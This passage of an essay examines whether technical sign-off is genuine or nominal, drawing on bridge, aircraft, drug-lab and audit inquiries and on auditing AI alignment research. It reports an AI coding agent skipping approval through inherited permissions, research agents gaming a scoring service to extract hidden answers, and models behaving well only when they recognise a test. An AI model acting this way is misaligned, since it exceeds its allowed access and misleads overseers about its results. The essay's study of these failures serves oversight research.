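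Faros publishes much more alarming figures from its customers' systems. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* attributes a 242.7 percent rise in incidents per pull request and a 54 percent rise in bugs per developer to AI. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits when managers worry about such numbers. 7ynk3r's account of DORA's report includes the same incident percentage, rounded, which is probably not independent confirmation.

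The defect figures should also be adjusted for the amount of code. Faros reports that each developer merged 16.2 percent more pull requests and that pull requests were 51.3 percent larger, so each developer merged about 76 percent more code (1.162 × 1.513 ≈ 1.76). Bugs per line would then have fallen by about 12 percent (1.54 / 1.76 ≈ 0.88), while incidents per line would have more than doubled (3.43 / 1.51 ≈ 2.3). These estimates are rough because the figures may be averages over different teams. Still, the same data can support opposite conclusions about quality, depending on whether one counts bugs or incidents.

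### Amazon's outages

Amazon's recent outages show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether review failed. In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down in one region, for 13 hours according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Financial Times blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Major changes normally need approval from several people, but Kiro bypassed that step because it had inherited an engineer's permissions, which were broader than intended, according to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*. Amazon calls the incident user error and says the same misconfiguration could have caused trouble with any tool. If these accounts are right, nobody rubber-stamped the change, because nobody was asked to approve it.

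In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours after a faulty code deployment. An internal briefing note, quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. According to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and that someone had removed the reference to AI before the engineering meeting.

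Amazon disputes much of this. It says that it introduced no new approval requirement, that only one of the incidents it discussed involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem. Amazon was describing outages from a single week, while the note covered a trend over several months. "AI-assisted" could also include changes that an engineer typed by hand after asking an AI for advice. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that the company has released no data that would let others check.

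Senior sign-off would have helped only if the senior engineers could catch what their colleagues had missed. In the wiki case, a reviewer who checked the engineer's work against the company's documentation might have approved it, because the documentation was wrong.

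## Inquiries that found technical sign-off had become nominal

Outsiders can rarely see what an approver did before approving, which is why the dispute over Amazon's outages is hard to settle. Official investigators can often demand the records and question the people who signed. Inquiries into a bridge, an aircraft, a drug laboratory and an audit firm have reconstructed in detail what the signers did before they approved the work. These cases don't involve AI, but in each one an expert approved technical work that other people relied on.

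### A design check that left out the joints

On 15 March 2018, an unfinished pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto a busy road and killed six people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), traces the collapse to a joint at the north end, where a diagonal support met the deck. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had miscalculated both the joint's strength and the load on it. The report lists an inadequate independent check among the contributing causes.

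Florida required an outside firm to verify designs this unusual using its own methods, then sign and seal a letter certifying that the plans met state and federal requirements. FIGG hired the engineering firm Louis Berger, which had first quoted $110,000, while two rivals had bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger agreed to do the same work for $61,000 and cut its schedule from ten weeks to seven.

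Louis Berger carried out part of the check, building a computer model of the finished bridge and calculating the forces in its supports. But it didn't analyse the joints, or the stages of construction, when the bridge would rest on different points. The engineer responsible told investigators that they had suggested analysing the joints, but that the designer hadn't agreed to the time and money. Investigators used the modelling software's output files to confirm what was missing. They found no evidence that anyone had changed the contract to leave the joints out. The firm's letters certified the plans without mentioning the omission, so its sign-off was nominal for the joint that failed.

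A reviewer who calculated the sliding force on the joint independently would probably have found FIGG's error. FIGG designed the joint for a force of 978 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force), but another of its own models, which should have given a similar or lower figure, gives 1,990 kips. That is well above the joint's strength, which FIGG calculated as 1,369 kips and a federal recalculation put at 1,130 kips. FIGG hadn't used the second model for this purpose, so a reviewer who only read its calculations could have missed the conflict.

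The state could have learned of the omission by asking Louis Berger what it had not checked. State rules already called for a list of the reviewer's comments when the plans were 90 percent complete, but officials let FIGG submit the plans without it. In November 2017, officials asked for the review documents and received them the same day, but having them on file did not prevent the collapse four months later.

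The official would also have found a problem by checking the firm's qualifications against the right record. In 2013, the state had rejected Louis Berger's application to work on complex concrete bridges because its engineers lacked the experience. A data error caused the state's website to list the firm as qualified anyway, and the firm told FIGG that it was qualified.

A second review never took place. In the days before the collapse, cracks more than 40 times as wide as engineers usually accept opened around the joint, and everyone involved in the project knew about them. At a meeting on the morning of the collapse, FIGG presented a plan to re-tighten the steel rods inside the diagonal. According to the inspection firm Bolton, Perez, someone there asked for the plan to be reviewed first, including by an independent reviewer. FIGG reasoned that re-tightening would return the bridge to a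 "pre-existing condition", so it wasn't a design change and needed no new check. The bridge fell during the work. The NTSB concluded that the re-tightening was a design change. A software team that sorts changes by risk can go wrong in the same way, because a change wrongly labeled low-risk skips the reviewer who might have noticed the error.

### An aircraft that everyone thought was safe

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded the accident was avoidable and found significant failures by the Ministry of Defence, by BAE Systems, which had produced the aircraft's safety case, and by QinetiQ, the independent adviser. A safety case is a documented argument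 that a system is safe enough to use, which lists the hazards and explains what controls each one.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's criticism that BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards on its list "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Some hazards had both labels, including a critical fire hazard involving a hot-air duct, so between 40 and 70 percent were unfinished. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE nevertheless gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that the job was complete and ready for sign-off.

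Anyone with the full list could have counted the open hazards without knowing anything about aircraft, but a count would have revealed only that the analysis was unfinished. The inquiry also found errors of fact and risk classification throughout the safety case, which only an expert reader would have noticed.

The inquiry's explanation for the poor work was misplaced trust. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, it describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case therefore became a "tick-box" exercise. But a good record says little about rare dangers. If a hazard destroys an aircraft somewhere in a fleet once every 50 years on average, the chance of getting through 30 years without an accident is

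*e*^(−30/50) ≈ 55%

The fleet's history was good evidence that it had no common faults, but the safety case was largely meant to find uncommon ones. According to *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the ministry accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

### A chemist with twice the output of anyone else

Annie Dookhan worked at a Massachusetts state laboratory, where she tested drugs seized by the police. In 2012 she admitted tampering with samples. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General reviewed more than 200,000 documents and interviewed more than 40 people, most of them under oath, for its *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014).

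The laboratory's quality control forms had spaces for two reviewers to sign as evidence that its equipment was working. The reviewers looked only at the chemists' ticks, and the investigators called the signatures "practically meaningless". On four days in May 2011, an instrument failed to detect the cocaine and codeine in a test mixture. Dookhan recorded that it had passed, then signed the records herself as the quality control reviewer. A director also approved the records without discovering the falsification, which the instrument's output would probably have revealed.

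Dookhan's volume of work was the most visible warning.

| Period | Samples tested by Dookhan | Next most productive chemist | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8,391 | 3,640 (annual average) | 2.3 |
| January to June 2009 | 2,586 | 1,584 | 1.6 |
| 2010 | 6,466 | 3,329 | 1.9 |

In a working year of 2,000 hours, 8,391 samples leave about 14 minutes for each, including weighing and paperwork. The same calculation gives the next chemist 33 minutes per sample. In 2010, Dookhan also spent more than 200 hours in court.

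High output alone didn't prove misconduct, because some samples are much quicker to test than others. Another chemist once tested 595 samples in a month, but 525 were marijuana, which is fast to identify. Dookhan's 902 samples in March 2004 included 420 powders, which take longer. Her managers also believed she worked extra hours without pay.

Those managers did notice the numbers. Dookhan processed 617 samples in December 2009, and her supervisor considered 150 to 350 a month normal. Two supervisors then audited her paperwork for that month, found missing entries and concluded that she was rushing. They didn't look at the instrument's data, which for one of the audited samples showed no cocaine in two runs and a strong signal in the third.

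Her colleagues found better evidence. One noticed that her preliminary results disagreed with the second chemist's confirming test more often than other people's. Another secretly checked how much testing chemical she used and how many microscope slides she threw away, to see whether she was doing the tests. Two discovered that she had forged their initials. The supervisors attributed her behaviour to haste. When one chemist went to the union, an official warned against defaming a colleague.

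In June 2011, managers discovered that Dookhan had taken 90 samples without anyone signing them out to her, and that someone had then forged an entry in the logbook. They moved her away from most testing but told nobody outside the building for more than five months. Until September, she kept signing quality control reports, including audits of her own samples.

The disagreements between first and second tests were probably the best early indicator, because they came from an independent measurement of the same evidence. But when a confirming test contradicted her result, Dookhan sometimes tampered with the vial so that the next run would match. The laboratory could have prevented this by having someone else prepare a new vial from the original evidence.

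The supervisor's monthly audits were too few and too weak to catch her. In 2009 they covered 61 of 23,322 samples, or one in 382. If 1 percent of all results were wrong, even a perfect audit of 61 random samples would have a 54 percent chance of finding no errors (0.99⁶¹). The supervisor also told chemists in advance which samples to expect and had them repeat only the preliminary test.

Investigators found no evidence that any other chemist had tampered with samples. But convictions based on Dookhan's work could no longer be relied on. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General later noted that the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 of them in 2017.

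### Audit reviews that never took place

Before a US audit firm can issue its opinion on a public company's accounts, a second qualified auditor must review the work and approve its release. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) charged the audit firm BF Borgers with skipping this step on a huge scale. It found that staff had copied the previous period's working papers and changed the dates. The papers described planning meetings that never took place and falsely recorded that the partner in charge and the second auditor had approved the work. The firm and its owner paid $14 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

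Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* describes evidence from the audit firm's own software that one employee used several usernames to sign as the staff auditor, the partner and the second reviewer, all within seconds. *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers With Fraud* (Sakowitz, Butler and colleagues, 2024) gives the same account of the SEC's order. The SEC counted at least 1,625 filings and disclosures that relied on work no second auditor had reviewed. Hamilton's article also repeats anonymous online claims that the firm sent work to unpaid staff abroad, but it doesn't report them as findings.

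Regulators had seen several warning signs earlier. PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022), a report by the US audit oversight board, notes that the firm had grown from 80 public company clients to 168 in two years. One partner was responsible for 147 audits. A partner who did nothing else in a 2,000-hour year would have had less than 14 hours for each. Two people served as second reviewer on about 96 percent of the audits, and inspectors doubted that either was competent to do so. All ten audits the inspectors examined had serious deficiencies, and in each one the second reviewer had missed a problem in a high-risk area.

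The inspectors also found that second reviewers all signed through one shared account, under the initials "DA", which other staff could use. They criticised this as poor documentation because nobody could tell who had reviewed what. The SEC later established that many of the firm's reviews in the following years hadn't happened. As at the drug laboratory, overseers had first adopted a milder explanation.

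The firm's clients couldn't easily have known this, because the law requires the oversight board to keep criticisms of a firm's quality control confidential for a year while the firm has time to fix them. The first public version of the report therefore left out the passages on workload and the shared account. The inspectors finished the report in December 2022, and the SEC's case covers filings up to June 2023.

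### Signs in the paperwork

Many signs recur across these cases. Most can also have an innocent explanation, so each is a reason to look further rather than proof that review has become nominal.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature dated before the review was due to start | Louis Berger certified the foundation plans three days before its contract was final | The firm had permission to start almost four weeks earlier |
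| Signature or review long after the event | A Massachusetts director signed a cover sheet six months late; BF Borgers reviewed papers after releasing an audit report | The reviewer did the check on time and filed the form late |
| Several people sign within seconds | BF Borgers | They met and approved the work together |
| Identical wording with new dates | BF Borgers | A standard template |
| More work than the hours allow | Dookhan; the partner with 147 audits | Easy items, unrecorded overtime or capable assistants |
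| Reviewer outside their competence | Louis Berger; BF Borgers | Relevant experience that formal criteria overlook |
| Lower fee or tighter deadline for the same work | Louis Berger | The first quote was too high |
| Approval with questions still open | Nimrod | The open questions were minor |
| People approve their own work | Dookhan | A clerical signature that nobody relies on |
| Objections that nobody pursues | Dookhan's colleagues; the meeting about the bridge | Someone looked into them and kept no record |

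Investigators got their strongest evidence by comparing signatures with records that the signers hadn't written to support them. These records were the modelling software's output at the bridge, the instrument's data at the drug laboratory, and the times of the sign-offs at BF Borgers. The signed forms were in good enough order to satisfy the people who collected them. Software teams already have similar records, such as which files a reviewer opened and whether they ran the tests, and can check them before an accident happens.

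BF Borgers was exposed partly because it copied old workpapers, a mistake that a language model would now help a firm avoid. Rewriting the text does less to hide impossible volumes of work, unqualified reviewers and unanswered questions.

In 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after a reader found references to works that don't exist. A corrected version disclosed the use of a language model. Published errors like these reveal little about how a report was approved. As with the fabricated references in conference papers, the people who approved the report may still have read the rest of it, and the refund, as a commercial settlement, doesn't establish what each of them did.

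### Hindsight and selection

Knowing that the Miami bridge fell makes the decision to keep the road open despite the cracks look inexplicable. Investigators can reduce this hindsight bias by judging people against standards that existed beforehand. Engineers already had a limit for acceptable cracks, and Dookhan's supervisor already had a normal range for monthly output, so neither judgement depends on knowing the outcome. It is harder to say how obvious the weakness in the bridge's joint was. Florida's manual didn't specifically require the reviewer to check every joint, and the NTSB says only that such a rule, applied by a qualified reviewer, might have prevented the collapse. The Nimrod inquiry concluded more firmly that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

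Selection is a bigger problem for using these signs elsewhere. A disaster requires both a dangerous flaw and a review that misses it. If one design in 100 has such a flaw, 99 of every 100 nominal approvals will do no visible harm, and nobody will investigate them. The cases also leave out reviewers who caught the flaws despite working under the same pressure or keeping equally untidy records.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reviewers approve work nominally, and that 80 percent of them have extreme workloads, as do 10 percent of the other reviewers. Checking for extreme workloads will flag 40 nominal reviewers and 95 genuine ones, so 70 percent of those flagged will be genuine. If a second sign occurs at the same rates and is independent of the first within each group, 32 nominal and about 10 genuine reviewers will show both signs, so 77 percent of those showing both will be nominal. In practice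 the second sign helps less, because signs often have a common cause. For example, an overloaded reviewer who reads everything may also sign late and reuse old wording.

Inquiries can help with the 80 percent in this example because they describe what nominal review looked like, but they are much less useful for the 10 percent. The Massachusetts investigation is a partial exception, because it also examined the work of chemists who had done nothing wrong. In many instances the second chemist had signed an instrument's calibration report days late, yet investigators found no report showing the instrument outside its limits. After discovering Dookhan's four days of false records, they checked 3,930 results from the same kind of test and found no other false records. The signatures on the laboratory's quality control forms were nearly worthless throughout, but most of the signed records were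 apparently accurate.

A nominal audit doesn't prove that the accounts are wrong. The PCAOB cautions that most of the deficiencies it reports don't necessarily mean a company misstated its finances, and Sakowitz and colleagues note that BF Borgers' clients didn't automatically have to amend their earlier filings. Those clients still needed new auditors, because investors no longer had any independent reason to believe the figures.

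These inquiries also don't show how common nominal sign-off is. BF Borgers came under scrutiny through inspections rather than after a disaster, but the PCAOB picks audits that look risky and warns that they may not represent even the same firm's other work. To estimate how common nominal sign-off is across a profession, investigators would have to pick approvals at random and examine them as closely as they would the approvals for a bridge that collapsed.

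## Reviewing research conclusions that cannot soon be checked

A wrong research conclusion may never lead anyone back to its reviewers, whereas after a bridge falls, investigators know which approvals to examine. If a company wrongly concludes that its AI model would never sabotage anyone's work, the model may still behave well for years because it never has a good opportunity for sabotage. A mistaken explanation of a model's behavior can last even longer, since other researchers may build on it without testing it.

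### How little a quiet year proves

Let *s* be the chance that a wrong conclusion causes a visible failure within a given period, and assume that right conclusions never do. A period without failure then multiplies the odds that the conclusion is right by

1 / (1 − *s*)

In the earlier software example, 60 percent of missed flaws surfaced within 90 days, so three months without a flaw surfacing multiply the odds that a change is sound by 2.5. A false safety claim might have only a 2 percent chance of coming to light in any given year. One year without a problem would then multiply the odds that the claim is sound by 1.02, and ten years by only 1.22. Almost any reviewer of such claims would therefore look excellent if judged by the errors found later.

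Science usually corrects its errors eventually, but this can take decades. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, and physicists gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The paper is about alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Waiting for events to expose an error is dangerous in this field because a company could deploy a misaligned AI based on a mistaken assessment.

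An auditor who can't wait for failures has to create something else to compare the approvals with.

### Reanalysis and replication

A second team can analyse the raw data without knowing the result. Suppose a research agent reports that a model gave misleading answers in 20 of 2,000 conversations, and a reviewer approves the finding. The auditor gives the second team all the conversations and the definition of "misleading", but not the write-up or the analysis code. The team finds misleading answers in 60. Comparing the two lists shows that the agent's script had counted every conversation that ended in an error message as not misleading. A reviewer who read only the write-up couldn't have known this.

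The second team shouldn't know the reported figure, because people tend to stop looking for mistakes once their own number comes close to the expected one. Competent teams can also disagree about borderline answers, so the auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference would count against the original finding.

Reanalysis can't fix bad data. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests whether a model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) and names the test file `scheming_test.py`. A model that sees the name may behave well because it knows it is being tested. Anyone who then reanalyses the transcripts will correctly confirm that it behaved well.

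A replication collects new data, so it may avoid that problem. The auditor should choose findings to replicate at random, because people would probably pick the surprising ones. If a laboratory replicates 20 of its 400 approved findings and five fail, the estimated failure rate is 25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 11 to 47 percent.

Some true findings fail to replicate through bad luck, however. If replications confirm 90 percent of true findings and 5 percent of false ones, the share of approved findings that are false, *q*, satisfies

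0.95 × *q* + 0.10 × (1 − *q*) = 0.25

which gives a *q* of about 18 percent, or roughly 70 of the 400. That is an estimate of how reliable the approved work is, but not of what the reviewers contributed. To measure their contribution, the laboratory also has to replicate some findings that reviewers rejected. If 18 percent of those are false too, the reviewers might as well have drawn lots.

### Sealed problems and recorded forecasts

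An auditor can also set a whole research problem whose answer only the auditor knows. This tests the agents that do the research together with the people who approve it, whereas inserted errors test whether a reviewer notices a fault in a piece of work.

For example, the auditor trains 20 small models and gives ten of them a hidden habit, such as answering less helpfully when a user mentions a competitor. Research agents investigate all 20 and report that 14 are clean, including four that have the habit. Reviewers approve nine of the ten correct "clean" reports and three of the four wrong ones. The ratio of those approval rates is 0.9 / 0.75, or 1.2, so an approval adds little evidence that a model is clean. The agents had already caught six of the ten models with the habit, and the reviewers caught one more. The estimate is very rough because it rests on only four wrong reports. If reviewers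 had rejected one more of them, the ratio would have been 1.8.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two other sources of problems with known answers. One is research completed after the AI's training cutoff, so that the AI can't recall the result. The other is work that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't. The non-expert reviews it with whatever help the laboratory proposes to give its own reviewers, and the expert then grades the decision. This is useful because human researchers may soon be in the non-expert's position, approving work beyond their own ability.

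Forecasts need less preparation. Before deciding on a finding, the reviewer writes down the probability of a result that will be known soon, such as the same method working on a larger model. The auditor later scores each forecast by squaring the difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the result occurred and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. The table shows three invented reviewers who each make 100 forecasts, 60 of which come true.

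| Reviewer's forecasts | Average score |
|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.33 |
| 60% every time | 0.24 |
| 80% for 60 results (48 come true) and 30% for the other 40 (12 come true) | 0.18 |

Forecasting 50 percent every time would score 0.25, so the confident first reviewer does worse than someone who knows nothing. The second knows the general success rate but can't tell stronger findings from weaker ones, and could make the same forecasts without opening the papers. Only the third has shown judgement about individual findings. That judgement could come partly from reading summaries, so the auditor should compare reviewers with colleagues who saw only the summaries, as in a comprehension test.

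Forecasts can test a reviewer's judgment only on questions that someone will soon be able to answer. A good score for predicting benchmark results doesn't establish that a reviewer is also good at judging whether a model is safe, although they may be.

### The same methods with the opposite result

Reviewers may review a study less strictly because they like its conclusion. To test for this, an auditor prepares two versions of a study with identical methods and opposite results, and gives each to a random half of the reviewers.

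For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal referees versions of a manuscript with the same methods but different results. Referees whose version supported their theoretical outlook rated the methods 4.2 on average, on a scale up to 6, while those whose version contradicted it rated them 2.4. An accidental typing error had also made the manuscript inconsistent. It was noticed by 25 percent of the referees who got agreeable results and 71 percent of those who got disagreeable ones. Mahoney split the referees among several versions, so each group was small.

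Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) ran a larger trial with referees at two orthopaedic journals, described in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*. When the manuscript reported a difference between two treatments, 97.3 percent of referees recommended publishing it, compared with 80.0 percent when it reported no difference. Referees scored the identical methods at 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the no-difference version. They also found about half as many of the deliberately inserted errors in the positive version, an average of 0.41 compared with 0.85.

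In AI safety, the welcome result will often be that the model is safe, because a company can then release it. Reviewers could still reasonably treat the two versions somewhat differently. A reviewer with good evidence that a model is safe should want more support for a report that it is dangerous than for one that agrees with what they already know. It is harder to excuse reviewers for noticing more errors in one version than in the other, because an error in the methods is there whatever the result.

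Equal treatment of the two versions doesn't by itself show careful review, because someone who approves everything without reading will also treat them identically. The swap therefore works best when both versions contain the same planted flaw, as in the orthopaedic trial. It is also easy to run on AI reviewers, which can read each version in a separate session with no memory of the other.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

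All five tests compare one judgement with another, so they are much less informative when both judgements contain the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be common in AI-run research, because copies of a model share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and whole fields share assumptions.

| Test | Example of a shared mistake it would miss |
|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Both teams use a definition of "misleading" that leaves out evasive answers |
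| Replication | The model recognises the new experiment as a test, as it did the old one |
| Sealed problems | The auditor builds only the kinds of hidden habit that researchers already look for |
| Recorded forecasts | Reviewers correctly predict a score that doesn't measure what they think it does |
| Result swap | Reviewers accept the same faulty method whichever result it produces |

Shared mistakes can also lead reviewers to underestimate how many approved findings are false. The replication example assumed that false findings had a 5 percent chance of passing. If a shared defect in the experiments raises that chance to 50 percent, the same five failures in 20 imply that 38 percent of the approved findings are false, rather than 18 percent.

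The distortion grows when people combine many studies. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose each paper has an 80 percent chance of a favourable result if the model is safe and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. Ten independent favourable papers would multiply the odds of safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case unsafe models produce favourable results as often as safe ones. The ten papers then multiply the odds by only about 9.9. More papers of the same kind would hardly help, because the multiplier can't exceed 10 (1 divided by the chance that the theory is wrong).

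One experiment that doesn't depend on the theory would therefore be worth more than another hundred that do. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to read. They would score these studies by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. That would reduce the reading, but a faithful condensation of wrong conclusions would score just as well.

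### What is left to check in a formal proof

In mathematics, a computer can now do what used to be the hardest part of reviewing. Lean, a proof assistant, checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Anthropic's models proved the generalised version of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading them at 200 lines an hour would take a person more than 40 working years, but nobody has to read them to check the deduction, because Lean does that.

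People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for interpreting such announcements, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem (*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more). The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this error because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a valid proof of it.

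The statement of a theorem can be long too. Axiom Math's formal version of the classification of finite simple groups draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. At 200 lines an hour, someone could read those in 28 hours. Xena reported in November 2026 not yet having met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that the theorem has to list. The best evidence that the statement was right was that the system had proved it, because a wrongly defined group would probably have made the theorem false.

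Sometimes the code proves a different statement from the one the paper announces. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" and looks no further would assume that Lean had checked the main theorem even when it hadn't.

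*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes two useful precautions. The first is to list the axioms a proof relies on, since an unproved assumption can enter as an axiom. The second is back-translation. One AI model turns the Lean statement into literal English without correcting it, and a second model compares the result with the original conjecture, looking for faults such as a missing hypothesis or a changed conclusion. This makes errors in translating the conjecture into Lean easier to find, though both models could misread the same definition in the same way.

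OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof shows how much expertise it can take to compare a formal theorem with the claim it is meant to establish. The proof concerns whether quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts chaired by the physicist David Gross reviewed it. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had found that the initial formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, and the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind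 the proof; Lean does not check attribution.

That review was clearly substantive. The committee found a gap that a valid proof had left open, and it could have withheld acceptance if the stronger tests had failed.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is, roughly, that any low-degree polynomial whose value stays between 0 and 1 and varies enough must depend noticeably on at least one of its inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that an AI system found a proof during the third day of a run and that Lean accepted it. Four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case in August then read the proof, sent comments and wrote a shorter exposition. A new explanation of a proof is much better evidence that a reviewer understood it than a signed approval is.

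Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, hadn't yet understood the proof when it was announced. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he believed it anyway because it had a Lean certificate and experts had gone through it. He trusted the proof without reviewing it himself, but he says so openly, and both reasons can be checked. An earlier attempt in 2019, which had no such certificate, turned out to be wrong.

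Interpreting the theorem correctly is separate from checking its proof. The theorem rules out one kind of quantum speedup, for yes-or-no questions about random inputs. Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured that this kind didn't exist. But a computer scientist with 137,000 followers wrongly announced that the proof had killed the dream of "quantum supremacy", a quantum computer's ability to outperform ordinary ones.

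### A safety problem with a score

Most safety research has no equivalent of Lean, but some problems have a number to aim for. One is the task from Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, training a strong model with only a weaker model's answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

(trained model − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

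The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it is trained on the correct answers. If the weak teacher gets 60 percent right and the ceiling is 80 percent, the human researchers' score of 0.23 corresponds to 64.6 percent and the agents' 0.97 to 79.4 percent. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, and Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000.

The researchers removed the correct answers from the agents' workspace, but some agents recovered a few of them through a scoring service that accepted unlimited submissions. They changed a single answer, resubmitted everything and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer to that question. They did this for the five questions they were least sure of.

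In a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they did not need the weak teacher. In a mathematics task, they noticed that the most frequent answer was usually right. Some also tried many random starting points, kept the model that happened to do best and used it to train the next one.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Some shortcuts even raised scores on the standard harder test, which uses questions chosen to differ from the training data. So a reviewer who saw only the final score, or even the score on this harder test, could have approved a method unrelated to the research question.

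Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' ideas on new datasets. Both worked on mathematics, but one failed on code. They also tried a leading idea on Anthropic's production systems, where it gained 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it badly, and they tried only one simple way of extracting the larger model's preferences, so the result doesn't settle whether the idea can work at that scale.

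In an August 2026 follow-up, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, as measured by public benchmarks. The best method against deception still worked when Anthropic checked it with Petri, a separate automated audit that tests a model over several turns of conversation, and when Anthropic tried it on a model 4.5 times as large. Agreement between two different measures is better evidence than a high score on one, though the people and models that designed both may have overlooked the same kinds of deception. Anthropic describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging".

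### Whether checking is easier than producing

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is "number-go-up" research, where the main question is whether a clear measure improved. In "normal science", people judge experiments, predictions and mathematics, and they have a good record of doing so. "Conceptual research" has neither useful experiments nor formal proofs, so people have to evaluate it mostly by thinking about it. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement or making clear progress.

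Carlsmith thinks much alignment research looks like normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating that part. But someone also has to decide what an honesty test on today's models implies about a more capable model in an untested situation. That judgment is closer to conceptual research, and safety conclusions often depend on it.

Optimists reply that checking is usually easier than producing. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. The Yang–Mills committee took about a month to assess a proof of something that people had failed to prove for decades. Carlsmith adds that other sciences and AI companies' product research face similar evaluation problems, so there will be money for solving them. But the solutions may come too late, and mistakes in those fields may matter less.

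The optimists are right about work that comes with something specific to check, such as a proof or a method that anyone can run on new data. A claim of safety is harder to check because it implies that nobody has overlooked anything important. A reviewer can usually verify a flaw that an AI points out in the argument, but may have to repeat much of the search to verify an AI's claim that there are none. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for outcomes will eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify.

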